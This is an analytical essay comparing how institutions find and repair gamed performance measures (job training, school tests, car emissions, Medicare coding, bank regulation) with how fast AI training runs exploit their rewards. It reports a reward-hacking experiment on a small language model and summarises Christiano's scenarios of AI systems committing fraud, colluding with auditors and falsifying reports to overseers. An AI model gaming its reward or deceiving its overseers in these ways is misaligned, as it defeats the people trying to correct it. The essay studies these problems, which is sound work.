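# Metric revision in institutions and the adaptation speed of machine optimizers

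## What is the argument about slow gamers and fast optimizers?

Institutions judge work by numbers such as test scores, crime counts and job-placement rates. People with a stake in such a number learn ways to improve it that do nobody any good, and eventually the institution changes the number. AI systems that learn by trial and error exploit the numbers their developers train them on in much the same way, but the timing can be very different.

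A 1982 US law set up a job-training programme for poor adults. The Department of Labor rewarded local training centres largely for the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their file. *Making Government Accountable* (2003), by the economists Courty and Marschke, reports that the centres had some choice of day and used it to make their results look better, and that the department phased out the measure in 1990. For comparison, *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training AI models. The company asked a small language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it whenever a story contained the arbitrary word "copper". The word appeared in about three stories in a thousand before training and in half of them after 45 rounds. The company says that reproducing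 this kind of behaviour costs less than a dollar and takes less than half an hour.

Comparing the eight years with the half hour is not quite fair, because the eight years include the time the department took to notice that something was wrong and agree on a replacement. The half hour covers only what the model did, and the experimenters had planted the flaw for it to find. A fair comparison has to separate the time spent finding a flaw from the time spent repairing it.

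### Measures, proxies and rewards

A *measure*, or metric, is a number used to judge performance. Most measures are *proxies*, meaning they stand in for a goal that is harder to observe. The training programme was meant to raise people's earnings over the rest of their working lives above what they would have earned without training. Nobody can measure that gain at the end of a course. A proper experiment at 16 of the programme's roughly 620 centres took seven years, so the department counted jobs instead.

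*Gaming* means raising a measure without serving the goal it stands for, and an *exploit* is one way of gaming a particular measure. The *evaluator* is the person, institution or company that sets the measure, checks it and revises it.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistic becomes a worse guide once people have a reason to influence it. Courty and Marschke give an example. Suppose an agency finds, before any money is at stake, that the centres with the highest employment rates also raise their trainees' earnings the most. The employment rate looks like an excellent proxy, so the agency starts to pay for it. If the easiest way to raise the rate is to manipulate dates, and this takes staff time away from training, the centres with the best figures may now be the ones that help their trainees least. The original correlation was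 genuine, but the agency couldn't use it to predict what the centres would do once their budgets depended on the employment rate.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), an AI model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the *reward*, each attempt is a *rollout*, and a task together with its scorer is an *RL environment*. A *step* is one update, after a batch of rollouts, to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The model wrote the forest stories in batches of 128, so by step 45 it had written fewer than 6,000.

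An *optimizer* is any process that searches for whatever raises a measure. Here it is usually a training algorithm or the AI system it produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model games the reward it trains on or a test it takes. The US standards agency NIST describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. According to Prime Intellect, the problem arises because a reward has to be something a program can measure, so it is always simpler than the developer's intention, which is described in human terms.

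### The revision cycle

Courty and Marschke describe the history of the job-training measures as a loop. The federal agency sets a measure, local managers learn to game it, the agency finds out and rewrites the measure, and the managers may then start again on the new one. This is the *revision cycle*, and two durations describe its pace. *Discovery time* (D) is the time from a measure's introduction or last repair until an exploit of it is common. *Repair lag* (L) is the time from then until the evaluator has noticed the exploit and repaired the measure. In a training run, D ends at *onset*, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts use the exploit.

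If the cycle simply repeats, people are gaming the measure for this fraction of the time:

L / (D + L)

In a hypothetical case where D is three years and L is one year, the measure misleads its evaluator a quarter of the time, which many institutions could tolerate. If D falls to one day and L stays at one year, the measure misleads more than 99 per cent of the time. To get back to a quarter, the evaluator would have to notice and repair each exploit within eight hours. Only the ratio of L to D matters in this formula, so a slow institution can do well as long as the people gaming it are slower.

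The formula leaves out how much damage an exploit does while it lasts. It also treats every repair as a return to the starting point, although a repair might close off a whole family of exploits or open new ones. Finally, it assumes that the evaluator is watching. If a developer checks the results only after a training run ends, L is at least as long as the part of the run that remained at onset.

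### The argument in six steps

With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. People or machines can game every measure that is practical to use.
2. People find and spread exploits slowly, so D is long.
3. Evaluators therefore have time to notice the gaming and revise the measure.
4. Machine optimizers find exploits much faster, so D becomes short.
5. Noticing and revising do not speed up to match, so L stays roughly where it was.
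6. So a defence that worked on people fails on machines.

Premise 1 has good support from both sides of the comparison. Courty and Marschke argue that the people who run a programme day to day learn every way to move the figures, while the people who design the measures work far away and lack that knowledge. Designers find out how an agency can game a measure only by trying the measure out. But not every measure that can be gamed is gamed. Prime Intellect found that how soon the same hidden reward took hold depended on how much the model could still gain by doing the stated task well.

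The other premises are claims about timing and causes, and each needs its own evidence. The historical record can be used to check premise 2 (*How long do people take to game a measure, and institutions to revise it?*). The "therefore" in premise 3 is a causal claim that could be false even if people are slow (*Do institutions cope because gaming is slow?*). Training experiments test premise 4 (*How quickly does a training run find and spread an exploit?*). Premise 5 has to be true both inside the companies that train models (*Do developers repair faulty rewards in time, and do the repairs last?*) and outside them (*Do evaluators keep up after a model is released?*). Even if it is true today, engineers or lawmakers might be able to change that (*Can evaluators be made faster, or optimizers slower?*). Theory is needed to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises (*What does theory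 predict when the gamer adapts faster than the evaluator?*).

### Schneier: institutions built for human speed

Bruce Schneier, a computer-security specialist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, made the argument about rules in general in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He defines a hack as a clever, unintended use of a system that follows its rules but defeats their purpose, at the expense of some other part of the system. Gaming a measure is one kind of hack. His favourite example is tax law, where the vulnerabilities are loopholes and a whole profession reads the law line by line to find them.

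Schneier gives two reasons for something like premise 1. The first is Kurt Gödel's theorem that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent, which Schneier believes is true of systems more generally. This is at best an analogy, because the theorem concerns formal systems that can express arithmetic, and a tax code is not one. His second and stronger reason is that nobody ever states a goal completely. If you ask a colleague to get you some coffee, he will pour a cup or walk to the corner shop. He will not buy a plantation or snatch a cup from a stranger, although you never told him not to.

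The colleague behaves well because he understands the context and means well, which weakens premise 3. Schneier himself says that no human being pursues self-interest without limit, and that even sociopaths worry about their reputation and about punishment. Limited time is only one of the limits he lists. If gaming stays tolerable mainly because of goodwill and fear of disgrace, then speed is not the main change when a machine takes over. A slow optimizer would still be a problem if it had no sense of context, and sharing our understanding of the request might keep even a fast one from being a problem.

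Schneier's conclusion still depends on speed. Finding a new hack has so far taken expertise, time, creativity and luck, and the ways societies deal with hacks "reflect the pace of human hackers". A computer might cut months or years of searching to days, hours or even seconds. Schneier imagines someone giving an AI the entire US tax code and telling it to find every way of paying less. He argues that no existing system of government could cope with hundreds of new loopholes at once, let alone thousands. The number of loopholes matters as much as the pace. If a legislature can close only a few a year, the rest wait, and the average L grows even though no single repair takes longer than it used to.

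Repair lags in human institutions already range from days to decades. When Congress capped a deduction for property taxes at the end of 2017, some taxpayers tried to pay the next year's bill before the cap took effect, and the Internal Revenue Service ruled within days on when they could. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to run their emission controls fully only during official tests, and nobody detected this for years, until university researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, a newspaper essay from May 2026, cites the carried-interest loophole, a US tax break that survived for decades in full view because lobbyists protected it. That last case counts against premise 3, because the loophole stayed open even though legislators had plenty of time to close it.

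Schneier has repeated the speed argument several times since 2021. In Berghel's *Bruce Schneier on AI Security (Interview)* (2024), he called his book *A Hacker's Mind* the longer version of it. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, an article about the book, he argues that software companies can ship a fix quickly while human systems change much more slowly, and that societies will need ways to close loopholes as fast as AI systems find them.

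In software, premise 3 is the long-held assumption that defenders will have time to patch a flaw after it becomes known. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) say in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that this assumption is out of date. Part of their evidence is a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which seven teams found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. This result is evidence about D, but it doesn't show how long the repairs took.

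The 2026 essay followed Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release. Schneier expects similar models to be just as good at finding tax and regulatory loopholes in institutions designed for "more human paces of cognition". He notes that software vendors can patch their systems in days, while a country generally needs years to amend its tax code.

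Schneier does not accept premise 5 as permanent. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them. In the 2021 essay, Schneier had proposed doing the same with draft tax laws, so that loopholes could be found and removed before anyone used them. He predicted that defence would win after a dangerous transition. For software, this seems plausible only if vendors can reach the machines that need the patch, and Schneier concedes that many systems never get one. The prediction is even weaker for tax law, because publishing a list of loopholes does not oblige a legislature to close them.

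### Christiano: overseers who keep patching

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), expects evaluators to reach the limits of their understanding. His *What failure looks like* (2019) starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Trial and error can reduce the number of reported crimes, but it cannot show whether the police prevented crimes or discouraged victims from reporting them. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goals because it can try a huge number of strategies for improving any measurable target.

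Christiano grants that revision works at first, as people recognise the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions against the worst abuses. Then the system becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning to correct, and correcting it also comes to depend on trial and error, which again needs an easily measured target. Eventually, millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals oppose large attempts at reform. He doubts there would be a clear moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong. In the revision cycle, L grows without limit because people stop noticing the problems, which is the first half of L.

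Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes this in detail. "Outer" alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Early on, an automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an impressive quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it so that everything looks fine. People fix these problems fairly easily. They penalise the adviser when a fraud comes to light later, train on corrected audit figures, and check the city by satellite.

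These repairs are better than patches for single exploits, because a model that expects a later penalty has reason to avoid frauds that nobody has thought of yet. But people can penalize only what they eventually discover. Later in Christiano's story, people audit the auditors and add hundreds of cameras, while machines design more and more of the factories, sensors and regulations. By the end, people can find out whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons only by asking another AI system, which was rewarded in training for the absence of trouble. To build better sensors, people would have to think of new problems in advance, and human thinking has become "hopelessly slow" compared with the automated world.

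Christiano's story is a scenario rather than a forecast. Compared with what he expects, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the result is worse. He assumes the world takes about three years to go from somewhat strange to runaway. He thinks a much faster change would be much scarier and a much slower one significantly less scary, mostly because people would then have time to solve the problems.

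Christiano and Schneier therefore disagree about what a remedy would have to do. A legislature that could amend its tax code in a week would address much of Schneier's worry. That speed would not help the overseers in Christiano's story, because they could change any rule but would no longer know which one was failing.

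## How long do people take to game a measure, and institutions to revise it?

If institutions survive because people are slow to game their measures, the historical record should show long discovery times and shorter repair times. The record is patchy because institutions write down when they introduce or change a rule, but nobody writes down when most of the people under it had learned to get round it. Estimates of D and L therefore have to come from audits, surveys and repeated tests, most of them done for other purposes.

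Three cases have enough dates and numbers to make estimating these times worthwhile: the US job-training programme, the school tests in one American city, and the European test for carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from cars.

### Job training

The job-training centres had some practice before the 1982 law. Towards the end of an earlier programme, the Department of Labor tried out measures of trainees' jobs and wages on the day a centre closed their file. The centre chose the day, and a trainee without work did not count as a failure until then. The department later observed that some files had stayed open "two or three years after last contact". Courty and Marschke think the centres were hiding their failures. This is plausible, although no money depended on the figures yet and slack record-keeping may explain some of the delays.

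The 1982 programme therefore included a fix from the start, which required a centre to close the file of anyone who had received no training services for 90 days. The department wanted to give staff some time to find people jobs without letting them keep files open indefinitely for those who found none.

Ninety days was enough time for training centres to game the employment rate. If a trainee had a job when her training ended, the centre usually closed her file that day, because she might later lose the job. If she had none, the centre waited and closed the file as soon as she found one, or on the ninetieth day if she still had none. A centre that cared only about its score would have done the same. Courty and Marschke calculate that the employment rate would have been about 20 per cent lower if centres had had to report it on the day training ended.

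Two findings suggest that centres waited to improve their measured results, rather than to spend the 90 days helping people look for work. First, at the end of the financial year, each centre found out whether it had beaten its target, and the count started again from zero. A centre usually reached that point with a stock of unemployed trainees whose files it could close now or later. Centres that were far above or hopelessly below their target tended to close these files at once, because the bad results could no longer affect that year's award. Centres that were only just above the target held the files over. A trainee's need for help is unlikely to depend on her centre's running total. Second, the centres that timed closures this way the most raised their trainees' earnings the least.

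Courty and Marschke do not say when the practice became common. But staff had already kept files open for years under the old programme, and can't have needed long to discover that they could still do so for 90 days. So D was probably short, and L probably made up most of the eight years until 1990.

In 1990 the department switched to measures of employment and earnings over the three months after a centre closed a trainee's file. Congressional auditors had found signs that the old measure encouraged quick placements rather than training. The department also dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed. Each centre's budget was fixed, so it could lower this figure only by having more trainees in work on the day it closed their files, which also encouraged quick placements. Courty and Marschke treat both changes as responses to what the department had learned about gaming. They also mention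 that companies selling classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure, so learning may not be the whole explanation.

In early 1994 Courty and Marschke telephoned managers at 16 centres, and 11 answered questions about the new measures. Nine of them said that case managers had begun to track trainees until the thirteenth week, when the measurement period ended. One centre called people in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and arranged counselling for anyone out of work. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothes, or pressed employers to keep the trainee on until the third month. All of them said that the help and the phone calls stopped after that.

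The evidence is weak because it comes from eleven managers' memories. This exploit, if it is one, was also milder than the gaming of closing dates. The revision did not end gaming, but it brought gaming closer to the work the centres were supposed to do. To look good, a centre now had to keep somebody in work for three months, and some of those people surely stayed in work as a result.

The measures then stayed largely the same until 2000, when a law passed in 1998 took effect. It doubled the follow-up period to six months and added a survey of trainees and employers, as well as a comparison of trainees' earnings before and after the programme. The comparison was a response to "cream-skimming", the practice of admitting applicants who would have found work anyway. Opponents of the measures had predicted cream-skimming when the programme began, and studies documented it from 1993, seven years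 before the comparison took effect. The comparison had a known weakness, because people's earnings tend to dip just before they enter job training and would recover without it.

The pace was slow partly because it took years and a lot of money to find out what training did for people. Researchers had to turn away some eligible applicants at random for 18 months and compare them with those who were accepted. The trial took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. The measures lasted eight and ten years, so a department that waited for such a trial before judging a measure would have got the results at about the time it replaced the measure anyway.

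### School tests

A school district can check much more cheaply whether its test scores mean anything by giving pupils a different test of the same subject, but few districts want to. For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) found a large, poor urban district that would allow this if they kept its name secret. Another district had withdrawn a few weeks before the testing because of the political risk.

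The district gave third-graders a commercial multiple-choice test each spring and published every school's median. It used a test the researchers call Test C until 1986, then switched in 1987 to one they call Test B. Scores are in "grade equivalents", which count a school year as ten months. A score of 3.7 is the level of the typical American pupil in the seventh month of third grade, about when the district tested.

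In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986 and 3.7 on the new test a year later, a loss of about half a school year. By 1990 the median had risen to 4.3, with much of the gain coming between the first and second years of the new test. To anyone reading the published results, the district's performance would have seemed to fall and then recover.

In 1990 Koretz and colleagues gave the abandoned Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median score was 3.83, four months below what the same schools had scored on it in 1986. Scores on the current test, Test B, rose by six months over roughly the same period. After adjusting for the different ages of the two tests' national averages, the researchers put the median school about six months lower on Test C than on Test B. Five of the 36 schools were at least a year lower on Test C, and one was lower by three years and three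 months.

The half-year drop in 1987 had causes other than inflation in the old scores, and Koretz and colleagues do not present it as a clean estimate of that inflation. Pupils were unfamiliar with the new test. Its publisher had also set the national average seven years more recently, against a stronger group of pupils, so the same performance earned a lower score. In reading, scores fell by eight months when the test changed, from 3.8 to 3.0, and regained only one month in the next three years. In 1990 the median school did about as well in reading on the old test as on the new one. If teachers in this district learned to game the new test within three years, they did so mainly in mathematics.

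Richard Phelps, who believes that high-stakes tests improve real achievement, doubts that the study shows even this much. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), he objects that a widespread belief rests on a preliminary conference paper about one secret district and two secret tests, which nobody can replicate. He points out that two tests by different publishers cover different topics and that a curriculum can change a good deal in four years. Children may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. And the conference paper calls the district's testing "high-stakes" without specifying the stakes.

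Koretz and colleagues had anticipated the objection about effort. A few weeks after the official test, they gave another group of pupils a second version that also didn't count, and the scores were within a month of schooling of the official results. Phelps replies that real stakes ought to have produced a difference between the two, so perhaps the official test had none. But the visible pressure in this district came from the publication of school results, which gave teachers a reason to worry but was unlikely to concern eight-year-olds much.

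The researchers also wrote a third test that covered the same topics as Test B but asked the questions in other ways, and pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics. Lorrie Shepard, one of the four researchers, explains in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that they had calibrated the third test against Test B in Colorado, where pupils knew neither test, so the gap should not simply reflect harder questions. Curriculum changes after 1986 do not affect this comparison, though Phelps may be right that they explain part of the decline on the old test. His complaint about secrecy also stands, since outsiders still cannot compare the questions.

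Phelps attributes inflated scores to lax security and cheating by school staff. Whether a teacher drilled the format or leaked the questions makes little difference to the timing of the cycle, because both raise the score without teaching much mathematics. The close match between the two versions of Test B suggests that leaked questions were not the main exploit here.

The district's timing was typical. Koretz told Education Week, in Hoff (2000), *Testing's Ups and Downs Predictable*, that it was "pretty much universal" for scores on a new test to start low, rise fast for a couple of years, level off for a few more and then slip. In Washington State, the share of fourth-graders who met the mathematics standard rose from 21.4 to 37.3 per cent between 1997 and 1999. Maryland's pass rate rose from 31.7 per cent in 1993 to 44.1 per cent in 1998, then dipped the next year. These figures show how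 quickly schools respond to a test, but not how much of the response is gaming. Shepard notes that Texas pupils made real progress on a national test that nobody had a reason to teach to, although less than the state's own test suggested.

Linn, another of the researchers, told Hoff that policymakers usually replace a test because they become impatient once its scores start to decline. If he is right, a test can stay in use after its scores have become inaccurate, as long as they don't fall. The district's inflated mathematics scores were rising when the researchers arrived, so nobody looking only at the published figures had a reason to replace the test.

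### Car emissions

In 2009 the European Union adopted its first CO2 standards for new cars. Each manufacturer's cars must on average stay below a target, as measured in a laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has for years compared these official figures with what cars emit on the road. The Volkswagen fraud is a separate matter and concerned other pollutants.

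The gap between cars' CO2 emissions in the laboratory and on the road widened between 2001 and 2016. Some gap is unavoidable, since no laboratory reproduces every hill, cold morning and impatient driver, and a constant gap would do little harm to a policy that aims at reductions. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, use data from a German website where drivers log their fuel and distance, and find that real emissions exceeded the official figure by 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37 per cent for cars registered in 2016. The ICCT's estimate from a wider set of sources rose from 9 to 42 per cent over the same years, according to Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*.

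Peter Mock, the head of ICCT Europe, blamed loopholes in the test for about three-quarters of the gap. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2016) includes specially prepared tyres and fully charged batteries among its examples. A car that starts the test with a full battery burns less fuel because the engine does not have to recharge it. Each trick lowers the result only slightly, and manufacturers seem to have added them year by year, so the gaming has no obvious starting point. The ICCT reported in 2014 that the gap had grown especially fast after 2007. Between 2009 and 2020, the official emissions of new cars fell by 26 per cent, while their real emissions fell by 12 per cent.

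The ICCT began publishing its comparisons in 2012. The replacement test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. For cars registered in 2018, when both tests were in use, Díaz and colleagues put the gap at 30 per cent under the old test and about 8 per cent under the new one.

Estimates differ on whether the gap then began to grow again as before. An earlier report, also called *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), found that it had nearly doubled, from 7.7 per cent in 2018 to 14.1 per cent in 2022, but the 2022 figure came from only about 2,700 cars. With more data from the same website, Díaz and colleagues find a gap of 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023 and no further growth in 2024. Fuel meters on board about eight million cars show a larger gap, probably because they include company cars, but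 it grew just as slowly, from 18 per cent in 2021 to 19 per cent in 2023. On the drivers' figures, the gap grew by about two percentage points a year under the old test and has grown by less than one a year under the new test. The revision therefore seems to have held up fairly well for ordinary petrol and diesel cars.

Manufacturers could also benefit from high results in the new test, because the Commission had proposed setting future targets as percentage cuts from whatever the test showed around 2020. A higher starting point would make those targets easier to meet, so manufacturers who had once charged the batteries before a test now had a reason to drain them. In July 2018, ten months after the new test began, the Commission accused manufacturers of inflating their results, as Müller (2018) reported for the news agency AFP. The manufacturers denied any trickery. According to the campaign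 group Transport & Environment, the Commission's evidence was that they ran tests with depleted batteries, adjusted the gear changes to burn more fuel, and declared higher values than they had measured.

Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge, are a much larger problem. Owners don't drive the large share of the distance on electricity that the official figure assumes. Díaz and colleagues find that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more than their official value, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 per cent more, or about five times the official value. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reports that the average excess over the three years was 99 grams per kilometre. The EU's 2021 target for the average new car's total emissions was 95 grams per kilometre.

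Manufacturers could cause this without cheating, by selling cars whose emissions the formula understates. The effect on the measure is the same as that of gaming, because official emissions fall without a matching fall in real ones. Excluding battery-electric cars, the official emissions of new cars fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 1 per cent.

The EU's test rules call for adjusting the plug-in formula in 2027, and Díaz and colleagues recommend reviewing it regularly because the gap is still growing. For cars in general, the law provides for a mechanism, starting in 2030, that would adjust manufacturers' results if the gap grows. Dornoff and colleagues argue that data from on-board meters could support such a mechanism from 2027. These meters have been compulsory in new cars since 2021 and their data go to the Commission every year, so the EU can follow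 the gap almost as it opens, but it still needs most of a decade to act on it.

### The cycles compared

The table treats each measure as the start of a new cycle. The values of D are estimates from the histories above. For the old car test, "common" means that the gap had grown halfway to its final size, which happened around the time of the ICCT's first reports.

| Measure | Exploit | D | L | What the revision did | What gaming followed |
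|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees in work when the centre closes the file, before the 1982 law | Keeping unemployed trainees on the books | Unknown, at most a few years | Unknown, ended by the 1982 programme | Forced centres to close inactive files after 90 days | Choosing the best day within the 90 |
| The same, with the 90-day rule (1982–1990) | Choosing the best day within the 90 | Probably under a year | About seven years | Moved measurement to the three months after closing | Support that stopped after week 13 |
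| Work and earnings over three months (1990–2000) | Support that stopped after week 13 | Under four years | At least six years | Doubled the period and compared earnings before and after | Not yet studied when Courty and Marschke wrote in 2003 |
| District mathematics test (from 1987) | Preparing pupils for one particular test | One to three years | Unknown, no repair by 1990 | The earlier change of test had cut scores by half a school year | Scores recovered by 1990 |
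| Old European car test (to 2017–2018) | Prepared tyres, charged batteries and similar tricks | About eleven years from 2001, or three from the 2009 standards | Five to six years | Cut the gap from 30 to about 8 per cent | Alleged inflation of the starting point for later targets |
| New European test, plug-in hybrids | Selling cars that the formula flatters | Under four years | At least six years, if the 2027 adjustment comes on time | Not yet known | Not yet known |

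Most of the discovery times in this table are a few years or less, so people do not look especially slow. The exception is the old car test, but a measure can look robust for a long time when nobody has much reason to game it. The ICCT's data begin in 2001, while manufacturers faced EU standards only from 2009. Counting from 2009, people took about three years to find the exploits, rather than eleven.

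In most rows that give times for both, the repair took longer than the exploit. The formula from the previous section, L / (D + L), gives the share of a measure's life during which people were gaming it. That share was at least 60 per cent for the follow-up measure in job training and perhaps 85 or 90 per cent for the measure with the 90-day rule. For the old car test, it was about a third if the clock starts in 2001 and about two-thirds if it starts in 2009. None of these is close to the comfortable case in which D is three times L.

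A second exploit also tends to come sooner than the first, because the people who game a measure keep what they have learned. The training centres knew about closing dates before the 90-day rule existed, and car engineers already understood how a battery affects a test result. An evaluator who repairs a measure usually faces experienced opponents, so the D of the first round is a poor guide to later rounds.

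Several of the lags had little to do with ignorance. Critics predicted cream-skimming before it happened, and the Commission can see the plug-in gap in its own data. When a problem was hard to notice, an outsider was often the one to notice it. Phelps recounts that John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, discovered in 1987 that every American state was reporting elementary-school scores above the national average. The district in the 1991 study learned about its mathematics scores from visiting researchers.

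The three histories are a small, non-random sample. Each is known because somebody checked the measure against something better, so the table omits measures that nobody checked. That probably makes the typical L look shorter than it is. It may also make gaming look more common, since researchers prefer to study measures they already suspect. But these cases give little support to the claim that institutions have coped because people take a long time to find exploits. The institutions lived with gamed measures for years, and if they coped, it was at least partly for other reasons (*Do institutions cope because gaming is slow?*).

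### The performance paradox

In their 1994 essay *The Performance Paradox*, Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta theorised that measures wear out even if nobody is caught gaming them. According to Encyclopedia.pub's summary, they start by observing that the number of performance measures grows quickly and that new measures correlate only weakly with old ones. If all the measures tracked the same underlying performance, they should agree.

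Meyer and Gupta argue that a measure gradually loses its power to distinguish good performers from bad. At first the scores differ widely. Then people learn what raises them, and the scores bunch together near the top, either because everyone has really improved or because everyone has learned the same tricks. Either way, the organisation can no longer use the measure to decide whom to reward, so it needs another. A new measure that ranked everyone as the old one did would have the same problem, so useful replacements correlate weakly with their predecessors. Paradoxically, organisations therefore keep control by never settling on a fixed definition of performance.

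The three histories fit the part about replacement better than the part about bunching. In the school district the scores spread out. By 1990 the best school had reached a grade equivalent of 8.4 in mathematics on the current test, while no school exceeded 5.1 on the old one. Among car makers, Díaz and colleagues find an average gap of 9 per cent for Toyota's ordinary cars and 26 per cent for Renault's and Fiat's. The training centres that timed their files most carefully helped their trainees least. These measures still distinguished performers, but partly by their skill at gaming. That is worse than bunching, because an evaluator can see when all the scores are alike, but a wide spread looks like evidence that the measure works.

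The theory suggests that if measures wear out anyway, an evaluator can replace them on a schedule without first proving that anyone has gamed them. The abandoned mathematics test gives some reason to think this could help. After the test had been out of use for four years, scores on it were four months lower, perhaps because teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it. But scores on the new test had made up much of their initial shortfall by its second year, so a district relying on scheduled replacement would have needed a new test almost every year.

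## Do institutions cope because gaming is slow?

If institutions cope because gaming is slow, they should get into trouble wherever people game a measure quickly. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, is a good place to check because it changed how it priced hospital stays nationwide in its 2008 fiscal year and has a record of every bill.

### A new price list for hospitals

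Medicare pays a hospital a set price for each stay, based on the category of the patient's condition. Under the old categories, a hospital often earned no more for a very sick patient than for a mild case, so it could gain by avoiding the sickest patients. To remove this incentive, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, replaced 538 categories with 745 that also reflected severity (CMS, 2009). Many conditions now had three prices, for patients with no complications, with a complication, or with a major one. CMS meant to divide the money differently among hospitals without spending more in total.

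Hospitals now earned more if their records listed more complications, and they began to list more. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, examined the bills (MedPAC 2010). Among the 152 conditions with three prices, the share of patients with a major complication rose by more than six percentage points in the first year and more than three in the second. Patients moved towards the more expensive category in all but one of the 259 conditions with at least two prices.

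To check whether patients had become sicker, the commission took the bills from 2009 and calculated average severity under both the 2007 and the 2009 rules. For the same patients, average severity was 5.6 per cent higher under the 2009 rules. CMS used a similar method and put the effect at 2.5 per cent in the first year and 5.4 per cent by the second. The discovery time for a whole country's hospitals was therefore about a year. In a 2005 study of an earlier price change, the economist Leemore Dafny had also found that hospitals moved patients into the diagnoses that had become more lucrative.

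Some of the newly recorded complications were real ones that hospitals had previously left out. MedPAC grants that severity can be measured more accurately from fuller records. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2019) examined whether hospitals used high codes more often where these paid more. They did before the payment reform, but the link disappeared afterwards, which is hard to explain if hospitals were simply inflating their bills. Whatever the mix of more accurate recording and inflated billing, Medicare almost immediately paid more for the same patients.

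CMS had predicted this. Its actuaries forecast an effect of 4.8 per cent, close to the eventual 5.4, and it planned to cancel the effect by cutting its rates by 1.2 per cent in 2008 and by 1.8 per cent in each of the next two years. But in 2007 Congress limited the cuts to 0.6 per cent in the first year and a total of 1.5 per cent by the second, and hospitals received $6.9 billion too much in two years. A later law told CMS to recover $11 billion of overpayments from 2008 to 2010. According to CMS's *Estimate of Medicare Documentation and Coding Adjustments* (2016), the recovery was to run from 2014 to 2017. The repair therefore took most of a decade, even though CMS had identified the problem in advance.

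Medicare survived this easily. The overpayment in 2009 was 3.9 per cent of what it paid for hospital stays, and its growth was limited because a hospital cannot record anything worse than a major complication. Long-term care hospitals, where more patients were already at the top level, had an increase of only 2.5 per cent over the two years. Hospitals gamed the measure for nearly its whole life, so L / (D + L) would be close to one here, but an institution can tolerate a small exploit even when it is permanent.

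### Kane's regulatory dialectic

The banking economist Edward Kane thought that regulated firms generally adapt faster than their regulators. His "regulatory dialectic" borrows Hegel's pattern of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. A regulator forbids something profitable, and banks invent a substitute that the rule does not cover. Supporters of the rule then press for a new one that covers the substitute, and the banks look for a way around that.

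Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, hypothesised that bank managers adapted more efficiently than the several agencies that competed to supervise them. If so, banks respond sooner than regulators when technology and markets change quickly, and innovation can eventually overwhelm the traditional forms of regulation. This is very nearly the argument about fast machine optimizers, applied to bankers forty years before Schneier's essay.

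Kane's *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, a chapter from the 1980s, attributes regulators' slowness to conflicting goals and rival agencies rather than to stupidity. It argues that an agency wants the firms it supervises to win business from other firms, but also wants to keep the peace among those it supervises, so it acts slowly when an innovation helps some of them and hurts others. Bank regulators might also have liked to stop the growth of money market funds, which pool investors' cash and pay them market interest, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised those funds and fought the attempt to give bank regulators that power.

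The same funds later provided a test of the theory. US law barred banks from paying interest on ordinary business accounts, so business customers had a reason to move their cash to a fund. Banks responded by sponsoring their own funds. These funds' share of the market for one important type of fund rose from 0.7 per cent in August 1987 to half over the next decade. In *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds*, Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues (2024) found that banks with more business deposits to lose were more likely to enter the market. They call their results the first empirical evidence of the dialectic.

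The evidence supports Kane about who moves first, but a decade is not fast. Regulators were slower still. They acted after investors ran on the funds in the 2008 financial crisis, and banks could not pay interest on business accounts until 2011. The next round was faster. Between 2010 and 2013, while regulators were still developing the new rules, banks were more likely than other sponsors to close their funds, and money moved into funds that held government debt and were exempt from the stricter rules. Jacewitz and colleagues count the closures as a second round of circumvention. That seems too favorable to the theory, because banks had less need of the funds once they could pay interest directly, and when a bank closes a fund that regulators consider dangerous, the regulation may simply have worked.

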